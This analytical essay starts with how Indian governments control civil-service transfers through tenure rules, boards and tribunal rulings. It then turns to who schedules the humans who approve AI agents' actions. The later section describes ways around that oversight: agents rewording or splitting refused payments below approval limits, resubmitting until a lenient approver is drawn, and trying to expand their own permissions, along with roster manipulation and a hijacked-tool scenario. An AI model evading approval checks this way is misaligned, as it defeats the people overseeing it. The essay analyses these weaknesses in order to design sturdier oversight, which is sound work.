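The loss of the hearing matters most, because an officer who sees the government's justification can point out that it is false, or that the government kept someone else in post in the same circumstances. A board that hears only from the department has to find such problems itself. The 2016 rules added one useful safeguard by requiring states to publish the annual report online, but the report's form has no column for the reasons behind an early transfer.

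A court may learn little from even an honest written reason for a transfer. A government can write that it needs an officer's experience elsewhere, which is often partly true. To judge whether that was the real reason, a court would have to compare the case with many others, as scholars did with Japan's judges.

### Do the states comply?

Nobody seems to have a reliable national count. In December 2025, nearly 12 years after the rules took effect, the central government wrote to every state to ask whether it had set up a board and whether the board was working. According to Indian Masterminds' *After a Decade, DoPT Asks States to Report on Civil Services Boards*, it did so only after a forest officer, Sanjiv Chaturvedi, filed a freedom-of-information request. He had asked which states had boards, and for details of officers whom governments had moved too early since 2014.

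The central government had apparently not been checking. In a reply about the 2013 judgment, the minister Jitendra Singh told Parliament that states submit quarterly reports from their boards. But when a tribunal asked the central government's lawyer about Kerala's reports, the lawyer said the state hadn't submitted any.

Some states barely let the boards operate. According to a case on the legal database Indian Kanoon, one state government told a tribunal that it had set up its board on 31 January 2014 and suspended it on 12 March. It argued that without a board, the head of the state's executive could order transfers. Vaishnav and Khosla found in 2016 that most states had stalled on legislation to protect officials from political transfers, despite pressure from the courts.

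Having a board doesn't guarantee stable postings. Uttar Pradesh told the Supreme Court that it had set up boards under orders from 2001 and 2007, yet its key district officers averaged only 1.3 years in a post, according to Mehta's figures.

With an average of 1.3 years, at least 35% of postings must have ended before two years. The share would be that low only if those postings had ended on the first day and the rest had lasted exactly two years. If officers were equally likely to leave at any time, nearly 80% of postings would have ended before two years. The same assumption gives about 52% for Kerala, where the average was 2.7 years, so many transfers can come early even when the average is above two years.

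These estimates don't measure how often states broke the law. Promotions and retirements explain some short postings, and Mehta doesn't give the years the averages cover. In his more recent example, which is harder to excuse, Telangana's municipal administration department had four commissioners in one year, one of whom lasted a month.

### Kerala's officers go to court

In 2023, Kerala's IAS association and two of its members sued the state in the Central Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between officials and the government. They said the state's board had met in 2014 and 2015 and then stopped meeting. They produced five transfer orders from July 2021 to May 2023, covering 36 officers in total, which they said the government had issued without the board. The government denied disbanding the board and said it would convene it whenever the law required.

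In November 2023 the tribunal told the government not to move IAS officers between cadre posts without the board's recommendation. Sixteen days later, the board was considering proposals for 14 officers. Documents in the case show nine meetings by the end of September 2024. The board could have approved every proposal, so these meetings don't show that ministers had less influence. But the order did make the government use a procedure that the officers said it had ignored for years.

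B. Ashok, one of the officers who had sued, became Agricultural Production Commissioner on 7 February 2023, while also running the agriculture department. On 9 January 2025, about four weeks before he would have completed two years, the government assigned him to a new commission on local government reform. The tribunal cancelled the move in June because the post required his consent and the government had not properly assessed whether it matched his rank.

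On 30 August 2025 the government moved Ashok again, to run a transport finance company. The tribunal suspended the order in September. The day before the next hearing, the government withdrew it and moved him to the personnel department. Onmanorama's *CAT wants minimum tenure for IAS officers* (2026) reported that none of the three orders had gone through the board.

The government argued that the board had to approve only an officer's first appointment to the state and transfers before the two-year minimum. This would have exempted Ashok's transfer, because by August 2025 he had been in his post for more than two years. The Central Administrative Tribunal rejected this argument on 6 March 2026 in *Dr B Ashok Ias vs Saradha Muraleedharan Ias*. The rules require a recommendation for "all appointments", and the tribunal held that every new posting is an appointment. It also noted that the government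 had itself sent cases to the board involving officers who had completed their two years.

The tribunal set aside Ashok's transfer to the personnel department and let him keep his post. He believed the Chief Secretary was acting vindictively, while the government said it had acted within its powers and in good faith. Officers can seldom prove a motive, but they can prove that a board didn't meet or that nobody asked for their consent, so procedural rules are useful even when the body that applies them is weak.

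But they may not protect an officer for long. The tribunal said the government was free to move Ashok if it followed the rules, since he had completed his minimum tenure. Kerala Kaumudi later reported that another official would run the agriculture department until Tinku Biswal returned from leave. The government had chosen Biswal to replace Ashok in August 2025. The litigation had delayed Ashok's removal by more than a year, which could matter a great deal to decisions due in that time.

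The tribunal also reaffirmed that the government could overrule the board, in answer to the state's fear that the board would become more powerful than the government. After the ruling, Kerala must consult the board about every transfer but need not follow its advice.

Part of the tribunal's order may already have been out of date, because it told Kerala to send the central government quarterly reports under the 2014 rules, and the 2016 amendment had made these reports annual. If the tribunal lost track of the current rules, an officer who has just received a transfer order may well struggle to keep track of them too.

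### Creating a post outside the rules

In the Kerala case, the government also kept control of posts by renaming or replacing them. The Director of the Kerala Institute of Local Administration was on the list of IAS posts. The government appointed someone from outside the service and later renamed the post "Director General", which it said was not on the list. At the Institute of Management in Government, where the listed post was "Director General", it created a new post of "Director" for a retired IAS officer and left the listed one vacant.

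The tribunal held that only serving IAS officers could fill these posts, whatever the posts were called. It reached the same conclusion about the Excise Commissioner, who runs the department that regulates and taxes alcohol. Police officers had held that job since 2016, and the government argued that the job involved investigating serious crime. Kerala Kaumudi reported after the ruling that the government had again given the job to a police officer, and that the IAS association planned to accuse the government of contempt of court.

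States must pick their police chiefs from a shortlist of three, but someone still has to choose who is eligible for it. The Supreme Court later ruled that candidates need at least six months of service left before retirement, according to LawText's *Supreme Court Clarifies Minimum Residual Tenure for DGP Appointment as Six Months*. The recruitment commission had wanted two years.

The minimum time that candidates must have left before retirement can affect who becomes police chief. A two-year minimum excludes many of the most senior officers. Under a six-month minimum, an officer close to retirement could gain up to 18 extra months of work, because the 2006 judgment gives a police chief two years in office regardless of retirement age. A government could use this to reward a loyal officer on the shortlist.

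### Giving the power to the Election Commission

During an election, the law temporarily gives control of transfers to India's Election Commission. The Constitution puts the Commission in charge of elections, and officials who help to run them count as on deputation to it until the results are out. The Commission can stop a state government from moving these officials, and can replace officials it doesn't trust, as it did with West Bengal's Chief Secretary in March 2026.

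The Election Commission of India's control over transfers during elections can prevent a state government from removing a district officer who refuses to help its candidates. But this control also lets the Commission transfer officers, and state governments don't always trust it. In April 2019, the Commission replaced Kolkata's police commissioner during a national election, and West Bengal's Chief Minister, Mamata Banerjee, protested that it was biased. Under a 2023 law, the President appoints election commissioners on the advice of the Prime Minister, another central minister and the Leader of the Opposition. The national ruling party can therefore outvote the opposition on appointments, which gives a state government run by a rival party some reason to worry.

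A government that knows roughly when a freeze on transfers will start can put the people it wants in place beforehand. In October 2025, West Bengal made mass transfers public on the day the Commission announced a revision of the voter roll, though the state may have planned them without regard to the announcement.

The Commission's control also ends soon after the vote. An officer who angers the Chief Minister by enforcing election rules may be working for the same Chief Minister again a few weeks later, when the Commission can no longer protect the officer from a transfer. Officials might therefore still give in to political pressure if they expect the government to win.

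### Letting tax inspectors choose in order of performance

Khan and colleagues tested a published rule for assigning posts among 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. Supervisors there normally moved about a third of inspectors each year, through an opaque process open to political influence.

Each inspector ran a tax area with 2,000 to 10,000 properties. Within groups of about ten, inspectors chose their next areas in order of their results, each taking the highest area on his list that was still available.

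Suppose there are three inspectors, Ali, Bilal and Danish, and three areas, which we can call Market, Suburb and Station:

| Inspector | Growth in tax revenue | Preferences, best first | Area received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ali | 18% | Market, Station, Suburb | Market |
| Bilal | 12% | Market, Suburb, Station | Suburb |
| Danish | 5% | Suburb, Market, Station | Station |

If Danish had raised revenue by 13%, he would have chosen before Bilal and got Suburb, his favourite. Bilal would then have had to take Station, so he also has a reason to work harder. A false list wouldn't help him, because if he ranked Station above Suburb, he would get the area he likes least.

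If Danish reached 13%, a minister who wanted to punish him for taxing a friend's warehouse could not stop him from getting Suburb. But someone who could alter the records might give him 11% instead, which would put him back in third place and send him to Station. The rule replaces the minister's judgement about where Danish should go, so the measurement of Danish's work matters much more.

Khan and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 41 groups to the scheme. To convince inspectors that the promise was real, the government immediately used the rule to assign posts in two more groups, based on the previous year's results. The study measured outcomes in the year before the other inspectors moved, so the gains came from the prospect of choosing a post and not from a better match between inspectors and areas.

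J-PAL's *Incentivizing Property Tax Inspectors through Performance-Based Postings in Pakistan* reports that revenue grew by 11.7% in the comparison groups in the first year. Growth was 41% higher under the performance-based posting scheme, or about 16.5%. In the second year, revenue grew by 30.9% in the comparison groups, and growth was about 30% higher among inspectors who had just joined the scheme, or roughly 40%. Total revenue was therefore only about 5% higher in the first year and 9% higher in the second. That is still a large gain for a scheme that added nothing to the wage bill. An earlier performance-pay scheme raised revenue somewhat more but almost doubled the pay of tax staff.

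### What happened when inspectors took part again

Khan and colleagues drew the groups again for the second year, so some inspectors took part twice. The second year of competition produced no additional gain for these inspectors. Having to defend a post they had just earned may have discouraged them, or they may not yet have known their new area well enough to find untaxed properties. They had also learned more about their rivals, so they could better judge whether extra effort would get them a better area.

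Inspectors who took part only in the first year continued to collect more revenue in the second, probably because the properties they had added to the tax roll continued to be taxed. The best performers also tended to choose larger areas, where a good inspector can collect more. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest using such schemes periodically. This would keep some of the incentive, but someone would have to decide when to hold the next round, and until then the old way of assigning posts might return.

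The scheme also creates losers. Only 15% of the inspectors could have moved to an area they preferred without making anyone else worse off. In most other cases, giving one inspector a better post meant giving another a worse one. The scheme kept everyone in the same metropolitan area, so nobody had to move house. A statewide version might provoke more resistance, especially from officials who had used their connections to get a post near home.

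### Who decides what counts as good performance?

The experiment shows that a rule can assign posts and motivate people, but it didn't measure whether politicians lost influence over inspectors. Politicians would still have had some ways to influence inspectors under a permanent scheme. Khan and colleagues formed the groups at random, but a tax department might put an inspector it disliked in a group with no good areas. It could also keep the best areas out of the scheme.

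Half of the groups in the scheme competed on growth in the tax they collected and the other half on growth in the tax they assessed, with broadly similar results. Both measures suit a department whose job is to raise revenue, but inspectors could have improved their results by overcharging people. Khan and colleagues' earlier study of performance pay is reassuring on this point, because it found that inspectors mainly added untaxed properties and corrected undertaxation.

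A good performance measure is much harder to find for officials who decide disputed cases. If a government ranked tehsildars by how much farmland they released for building, they would all have a reason to approve more conversions. A minister wouldn't need to threaten anyone, and nobody would have broken a rule. A performance ranking can therefore increase political control, because whoever chooses the measure can influence all the officials at once.

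Assigning posts by lot, much as a computer randomly paired participants in Abbink's bribery experiment, would avoid this problem. But it would give nobody a reason to work harder, and it might put people in jobs they aren't trained for, such as a road engineer running a hospital. Khan and colleagues' rule is attractive for tax inspectors partly because they all do the same job.

### Sending new officers to states by formula

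The central government uses a different kind of rule to assign each IAS recruit to a state. Suppose that, under the version described earlier, a recruit from Odisha asks for her home state, but the last officer Odisha received was also a native. She would go to the next available state in alphabetical order, perhaps Punjab. A minister who wanted her in Odisha would have to change the order in which officers had arrived there or the list of vacancies, and either change would also affect other recruits. It would be much easier to influence her postings after she arrived in a state.

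Timing also protects the recruits. The formula sends them to a state before they have decided any cases as IAS officers, so politicians have no decisions to punish or reward. Few politicians would know enough about a new recruit to predict how useful the person would be in ten years.

The formula still depends on the central government's choices. The Department of Personnel and Training's *The Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Rules, 1954* (1954) require the central government to consult the states before allotting officers, but don't set out a formula. In 2017 the government adopted a new formula that grouped the states into zones and had recruits rank them. It also reviews the number of posts in each state, normally every five years, which affects how many recruits a state receives. It can later move an officer to another state if the states concerned agree, and a sympathetic government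 could use this power to rescue an officer or do a favour.

### What people can still decide

Each of these limits leaves some decisions to people who may have an interest in the result:

| Limit | What it makes harder | What someone can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-year minimum tenure | Moving an official in the middle of a case | Whether to use an exception, and where the official goes next |
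| Civil Services Board | Moving an official without consulting senior colleagues | Who holds the three offices on the board, and whether to overrule it |
| List of posts reserved for the IAS | Giving an important job to an outsider | Whether to rename a post or create a new one |
| Shortlist for police chief | Picking any loyal officer | Who is eligible, and which of the three gets the job |
| Election Commission control | Moving officials to influence a vote | Whom the Commission replaces, and what the state does afterwards |
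| Choice by performance | Withholding a post that an official has earned | The measure, the records, and which people and posts are in each group |
| Formula for assigning recruits | Picking recruits for a particular state | The formula, the number of vacancies and every later posting |

These choices are most dangerous when the person making them knows whom they will affect. A government that sets the rules for a performance ranking before the year begins can favour a kind of work, but it will find it hard to predict how individual officials will rank. If it can change the measure in December, it can choose who ranks highest. An exception to a minimum tenure is easier to abuse than the formula for recruits for the same reason, because a minister who uses one already knows which official it will remove and which cases that official is handling.

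## Would whoever schedules the people who approve AI actions control the approvals?

An approver is a person who must sign off before an AI system may take certain actions. Most requests come from AI agents, which are programs that plan a task, act on it through other software, check the result and try again. An agent that runs a company's purchasing might compare suppliers and draft a contract by itself, then stop before paying anyone so that an approver can read the proposed payment and approve or refuse it.

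Someone has to decide which approver gets each request to approve an AI action. If one person can choose freely and already knows what the request is, they can nearly always get it approved without giving anyone an order. They have much less control if the approver is chosen by lottery, but there are still other ways to influence the result, most of them familiar from the civil service.

### Why it matters who can refuse

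*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and, in Forethought's view, probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials can also carry out an order slowly if they think it is unlawful, which gives courts and legislatures time to react.

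The 2025 report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence, but a smaller version of the problem could arise in any office where AI agents do most of the work. Suppose a permit office replaces 200 officials with agents and keeps 12 people to approve what the agents propose. A minister who wants an unlawful permit would then have to worry only about those 12 people, or the one on duty, instead of everyone who might once have seen the file.

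Approvers needn't be the only remaining check. Forethought also supports work on "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law and not just its instructions. Such an agent might refuse to prepare the permit. But if the agent misses the problem, or someone has altered the agent, the approver may be the last person who can stop the permit, and the power to choose the approver becomes very valuable.

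### Why an organisation might rotate its approvers

The reasons for rotating approvers are mostly the same as for customs officers. A supplier has more reason to bribe someone who will approve its payments for the next five years. An approver who works with one team for a long time may start to see every request as the team does. If only two or three people can approve the most dangerous actions, each also has a lot of power, and rotation would spread it.

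Fatigue is a more distinctive problem with AI. People tend to trust a system that is usually right, so an approver who has seen a thousand harmless requests may barely read the next one. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, pilots in flight simulators made errors around 55% of the time in some scenarios, even though they had the information they needed to catch the automated system's mistake in front of them. Shorter shifts might keep approvers more alert.

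The World Economic Forum article also argues that overseers lose their skills when AI does the work they used to do. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may no longer notice what a contract leaves out. Rotation could help if approvers spent the rest of their time doing the work themselves, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Rotating from one agent's contracts to another's would not preserve their skills, and they would have to keep learning unfamiliar systems.

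No published study appears to have tested whether rotating AI approvers reduces bribery, mistakes or anything else. The closest evidence is from laboratory experiments like Abbink's, in which officials favoured firms far less often when a computer kept pairing them with different firms. A company that rotates its approvers would get the same protection only if its roster were as hard to influence as the computer's pairings.

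### Who assigns approvers now

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, responsible for assigning people to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The same article preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". So a company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants decides who oversees the system, when they do it and what job they have afterwards.

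The European Union has amended the Act to delay this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring or credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product-safety laws. Most high-risk systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, advises organisations to use the extra time to prepare, and many seem to need it. Teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Such a chart doesn't show who handled a particular request or why that person got it.

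Human oversight under the Act can also mean watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than approving its actions in advance. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* lists a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, under which at least two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This is a useful precedent for requiring two approvers, but it would protect much less if the person who wanted the identification confirmed could pick both.

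Guidance on AI agents leaves the choice to the organisation too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Singapore's regulator IMDA advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly. Such an audit could include the roster, but an organisation could also audit only the approvers and not how it assigned them.

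### When software decides whether anyone is asked

Approvers can refuse only the requests that reach them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the software that turns an AI model's outputs into actions may also contain the approval checkpoints. They say that in systems with many agents, oversight may become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If agents produce more requests than approvers can read, someone has to decide which requests to let through without human approval.

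*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which software checks each action before it happens. The software can allow the action, block it, remove or change part of it, or pause it and ask a person. A written specification sets out where human review is compulsory, where an agent may request it and where it is unnecessary.

If the specification requires approval for payments above $10,000, a manager who gets this limit raised to $50,000 can keep every payment in between from reaching the approvers without changing the roster. Approvers also don't have to see each action separately. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software may check whether an earlier approval already covers a new action, so one broad approval from a careless person could let through a long series of payments.

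The design includes a safeguard against agents that try to expand their own powers. The program that coordinates the agents can propose new permissions, but a separate program checks each proposal against the specification, and changing the specification requires authorisation from outside the coordinating program. This should stop an AI system from quietly removing its own checkpoints, but an organisation still has to decide which people may authorise a change. If the same manager authorises changes to the specification and draws up the roster, that manager can either send a request to a lenient approver or remove the requirement for approval.

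Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times in each of three scenarios. A script approved every request so that the runs could finish without a person. The runs therefore showed that software can pause an agent at a checkpoint and record the result, but not how well people would judge the requests.

### Picking the approver

A scheduler can influence approvals through selection, threats and timing, just as ministers can with officials. Selection is the simplest to work out. Suppose that in a pool of 12 approvers, ten would refuse a bad request and two would pass it. The two might pass it without being corrupt, because they are less experienced than the others, too trusting of the agent, or so busy that they skim.

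If only two of 12 approvers would approve a request, a lottery that picks one approver gives it a 1/6 chance of passing. If the lottery picks two different approvers and both must agree, the chance is 1/66, because only one of the 66 possible pairs would pass it. But a scheduler who can choose freely could guarantee that the request passes by sending it to one of those two approvers, or to both if two must agree.

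| How the request reaches an approver | Chance that it passes |
| --- | --- |
| One approver, picked at random | 1/6 (17%) |
| Two approvers, picked at random, who must both agree | 1/66 (1.5%) |
| One or two approvers, picked by a scheduler who knows them | Certain |
| Ten attempts, each with one approver picked at random | 84% |
| Ten attempts, each with two approvers picked at random | 14% |

Adding a second approver greatly reduces the risk of an unlucky draw when approvers are chosen by lottery, but it gives no protection against a scheduler who chooses them. It also blocks more good requests. If approvers each wrongly refuse 5% of good requests, independently of one another, requiring two to agree raises the share refused to almost 10%. Having two approvers also doubles the reading, which could make fatigue worse. The figure of 1/66 assumes that each approver decides alone. If the second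 can see that a colleague has already approved the request, they may well just add their name.

This example assumes that the scheduler knows exactly who would approve the request. Iyer and Mani made a similar assumption about politicians and IAS officers, but a scheduler could learn this about AI approvers more easily than a politician could about officers. An approver who decides 50 requests a day decides about 1,000 a month, and the system probably records every decision. A scheduler could look up who approves most often, who takes the least time and who never opens the attachments.

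A scheduler who uses these records doesn't need an agreement with the lenient approvers. The approvers might sincerely think they were doing their job, and an investigator who looked for a bribe would find none. The scheduler may not intend any harm either. A manager under pressure to finish work would prefer approvers who don't delay it, and could end up with the same roster as someone who wanted bad requests to pass.

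Choosing approvers at random may send a request about a chemical process to someone who understands only payroll. An organisation would probably want to draw from people with relevant expertise, but that makes the pool smaller. If someone defined the necessary expertise so that only four of the 12 approvers qualified, including the two lenient ones, a single random approver would pass the bad request half the time. Two random approvers would both pass it one time in six, the same rate as one approver drawn from all 12. Whoever defines the expertise can therefore influence the approvals even if the draw itself is fair.

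### Asking again

A lottery also gives the requester a reason to keep trying. If each attempt goes to a new random approver from the full pool, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. Requiring each attempt to go to someone who hasn't yet seen the request raises that chance to 65/66, because ten attempts then reach ten of the 12 people, and the request fails only if the two left over are the lenient ones.

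Someone who asks an official for a favour ten times will probably annoy the official and attract attention. An AI agent can rewrite and resubmit a request in seconds, and may do so without any bad intention, because agents work by trying another approach when one fails. A lottery therefore needs a bar on resubmission. For example, a refusal could stand unless the facts change, and any appeal could go to several approvers who can read the earlier refusal.

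It can be difficult to tell whether a request is new, and whoever can declare it new can start the lottery again. An agent might reword a refused request, or split a refused $90,000 payment into ten of $9,000, each below the approval limit. Software that checks whether an earlier approval covers a new action would also need to check whether an earlier refusal does.

### Would an approver care about losing a short duty?

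The threat of losing a post works only on people who want to keep it. If engineers take turns approving requests for a week, twice a year, few of them will mind if a manager leaves them off the roster, and some might be glad. One could therefore argue that the analogy with civil servants fails, since an IAS officer may hold a post for a year or more and value it highly.

Even if engineers serve as approvers only briefly, they have the same reason to please a manager who wants a request approved as an official has to please a minister if that manager also decides their promotions. Full-time approvers have more at stake, and contractors may depend on the roster for their income. A contractor whose shifts fall from 20 a month to 10 after an unwelcome refusal loses half their pay without being dismissed or even criticised.

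A random draw gives little protection against this. Suppose the manager's power over promotions leads six of the ten strict approvers to pass the bad request. Eight of the 12 approvers would then pass it, so one random approver would pass it two times in three, and two random approvers would both pass it 42% of the time. The draw would still be fair, so nobody would find anything wrong with the roster.

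An organisation could weaken such threats by not telling managers how each approver decided. If two approvers must agree and the manager learns only that the request failed, the manager can't tell who refused it. This wouldn't work well in a team of three, where people would soon guess. It also conflicts with letting everyone inspect the records, since a record that helps an auditor catch a manager may also help the manager find out whom to punish. The organisation would have to give the names to the auditor and keep them from the manager.

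Even if no approver cared about the duty, the scheduler could still influence approvals by choosing who is on duty and when. A lenient engineer who hopes never to do the work again will still approve a bad request.

### Waiting for the right person

Suppose the 12 approvers take turns, each working alone for a week, in an order drawn at random. A bad request that must be submitted this week has a 1/6 chance of reaching a lenient approver. If the requester can see the roster and choose any of the next six weeks to submit the request, the chance that a lenient approver will be on duty in one of them rises to 77%. The requester needs only a copy of the schedule, not power over it. Criminal groups, for example, bought the rotation schedule of Mexico's customs service.

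A scheduler who can change the roster can act immediately. Ashok Khemka had four days to act after his transfer order, but software could take a request away from an approver in seconds, perhaps while they were still reading it. The official reason might be that the approver's shift had ended or the queue was too long.

If the system proceeds with an action when nobody responds within an hour, a scheduler can also get a request through by leaving the night shift empty. If the system waits for an answer instead, an empty shift will delay harmless requests along with harmful ones, and people will soon ask for an exception.

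An organisation could avoid most of these problems by choosing the approver at random only after it receives the request. For example, it could publish a numbered list of the 12 approvers, then use a random number that an outside body announces after the request arrives. If the number is 8,431, dividing it by 12 leaves a remainder of 7, so approver 7 gets the case. Anyone could check the result. The organisation would have to fix the list before the number is announced, because a scheduler who could renumber it afterwards could give the case to anyone.

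### Could the logs expose a skewed roster?

AI systems can record far more than a government office does, so a scheduler who favours lenient approvers should be easier to catch than a minister who transfers civil servants for political reasons. Forethought proposes comprehensive logging of how governments use AI, and software that flags suspicious activity to oversight bodies. These measures are a good way to catch a scheduler who cheats often.

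Suppose an organisation says it assigns requests at random, and an auditor looks at the last 20 sensitive ones. The two lenient approvers make up one-sixth of the pool, so they should have handled three or four. The auditor finds that they handled 12. The chance of their handling exactly k requests under random assignment is

C(20, k) × (1/6)^k × (5/6)^(20−k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 20. Adding up the results for every k from 12 to 20 gives a chance of about 1 in 65,000.

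An auditor who didn't know in advance which approvers were lenient would have to check all 66 possible pairs, which gives more chances to find something odd. Even so, if assignments were random, the chance that at least one pair would handle 12 or more of the 20 requests is at most about 1 in 1,000. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the assignments weren't random, but couldn't tell from this who had interfered or why.

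A scheduler who cheats rarely would be much harder to catch. If they steer only three of the 20 requests and leave the other 17 to chance, the lenient pair will handle about six on average. A fair lottery would give the pair six or more about 10% of the time, so few auditors would investigate. A single request sent to a lenient approver wouldn't be evidence of steering, since that would happen by chance one time in six. The scheduler may need only one approval if it could release a dangerous piece of software or empty an account.

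The test also works only if assignments are supposed to be random. If a manager assigns requests by expertise or availability, there may be a harmless reason why two people handled most of them. The auditor has to decide which requests count as sensitive without knowing who handled them, because otherwise the auditor could create a pattern by choosing which requests to include.

Records can also be missing or misleading. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short if sensitive requests are rare, and the logs may not show who was on duty or who changed the roster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments.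 The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A scheduler's changes could likewise look normal because changing the roster is the scheduler's job.

Finally, a test of the roster can't detect threats. If the manager controls promotions and the lottery is fair, the lenient pair will handle their normal share, and the other approvers will pass the bad requests themselves. An auditor could sometimes find this by sending approvers fake requests they should refuse, much as researchers tested Rajasthan's police stations by reporting invented crimes. But approvers who want to please the manager only have to pass the requests the manager cares about, and the auditor may not know which those are.

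### Don't managers have this power anyway?

A company that never rotates its approvers still has to appoint them, so the manager could choose a lenient person at the start, keep them for ten years and get every bad request approved. On this view, rotation doesn't create the scheduler's power and might reduce it, since the manager would have to find a new lenient person each time.

A permanent approver whom the manager has chosen for leniency is worse than one chosen at random, and rotation by lottery would be a clear improvement. But if the manager controls the roster, rotation lets them choose again after seeing the requests. A manager who appoints an approver for five years has to guess which requests will arrive and how that person will decide them, while one who draws up a new roster every week can look at the queue first.

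Rotation also makes each change less noticeable. If a permanent approver is replaced the day before a controversial decision, colleagues will probably ask why. With weekly turns, approvers change 52 times a year and nobody expects a reason. Bad postings for Japan's judges are hard to question for the same reason when they arrive on schedule.

Whether rotating approvers helps depends on who is most likely to try to corrupt the approvals. Rotation may help against a supplier who bribes a long-serving approver, even if a manager draws up the roster, as long as the manager is honest. But if the main danger is the manager, regular rotation under the manager's control could be worse than a permanent approver whom someone else appointed and whom the manager couldn't easily remove.

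### Dividing the scheduler's power

An organisation can give the scheduler's various powers to different people. The following designs are illustrations, and real organisations may mix them.

| Design | Who sets the pool | Who draws the names | Who grants exceptions | Who decides the approver's next job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's roster | The manager | The manager | The manager | The manager |
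| Automatic roster | The manager | Software, using the manager's settings | The manager | The manager |
| Lottery only | The manager | A public random number | The manager | The manager |
| Outside firm | The firm | The firm | The manager, under the contract | The firm, which wants the manager to renew the contract |
| Divided powers | An audit committee | A public random number | Someone outside the department making the request | A department that makes no such requests |

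An automatic roster can look neutral when it isn't. A manager who sets the software to give urgent requests to whoever answers fastest may be sending them all to the person who reads least carefully. No one would have chosen that person by name, and the manager might not realise that the setting does this.

The lottery stops the manager from picking an approver for a particular request, but the manager can still shrink the pool or use promotions as a threat. In the earlier example, either tactic raised the chance that a single randomly chosen approver would pass the bad request from 17% to at least 50%. A lottery alone would therefore improve a company's protection mainly against a manager who used neither tactic.

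Outside approvers don't depend on the company's manager for promotion, but the firm that employs them depends on the company for business. If the firm refuses too many requests, it may lose the contract, so its own managers could give strict approvers less work. The firm would be freer to refuse requests if someone other than the company's manager chose it and renewed its contract.

If the powers are divided, a dishonest manager would need help from several people, any of whom could report the attempt. Forethought similarly suggests that governments require several parties to authorise some uses of autonomous weapons. But the audit committee and all the departments may answer to the same chief executive or minister, who could pressure them all. India's Civil Services Boards have this weakness, because their members owe their posts to the government they advise. To protect itself from its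 own chief executive, a company would have to give at least one of the powers to someone the chief executive can't replace.

The full arrangement would be too slow and expensive for every small payment or software update. It makes more sense for a few actions that could do great harm or that nobody can undo. A scheduler also has the most reason to cheat on these requests. Someone would still have to decide which actions qualify.

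Some requests are urgent, and a randomly drawn approver may be asleep or on holiday. But if the manager may declare 5% of requests urgent and choose who approves them, a manager with one bad request to get through will declare it urgent, and the lottery for the other 95% won't stop it. It would be safer to keep a few approvers on call and draw at random among them, even in an emergency. With four on call, of whom at most one is lenient, a bad request would pass no more than a quarter of the time with one approver, and never if two had to agree. To guarantee that mix, though, the person who sets the on-call list would have to know which approvers are lenient and want to keep them apart.
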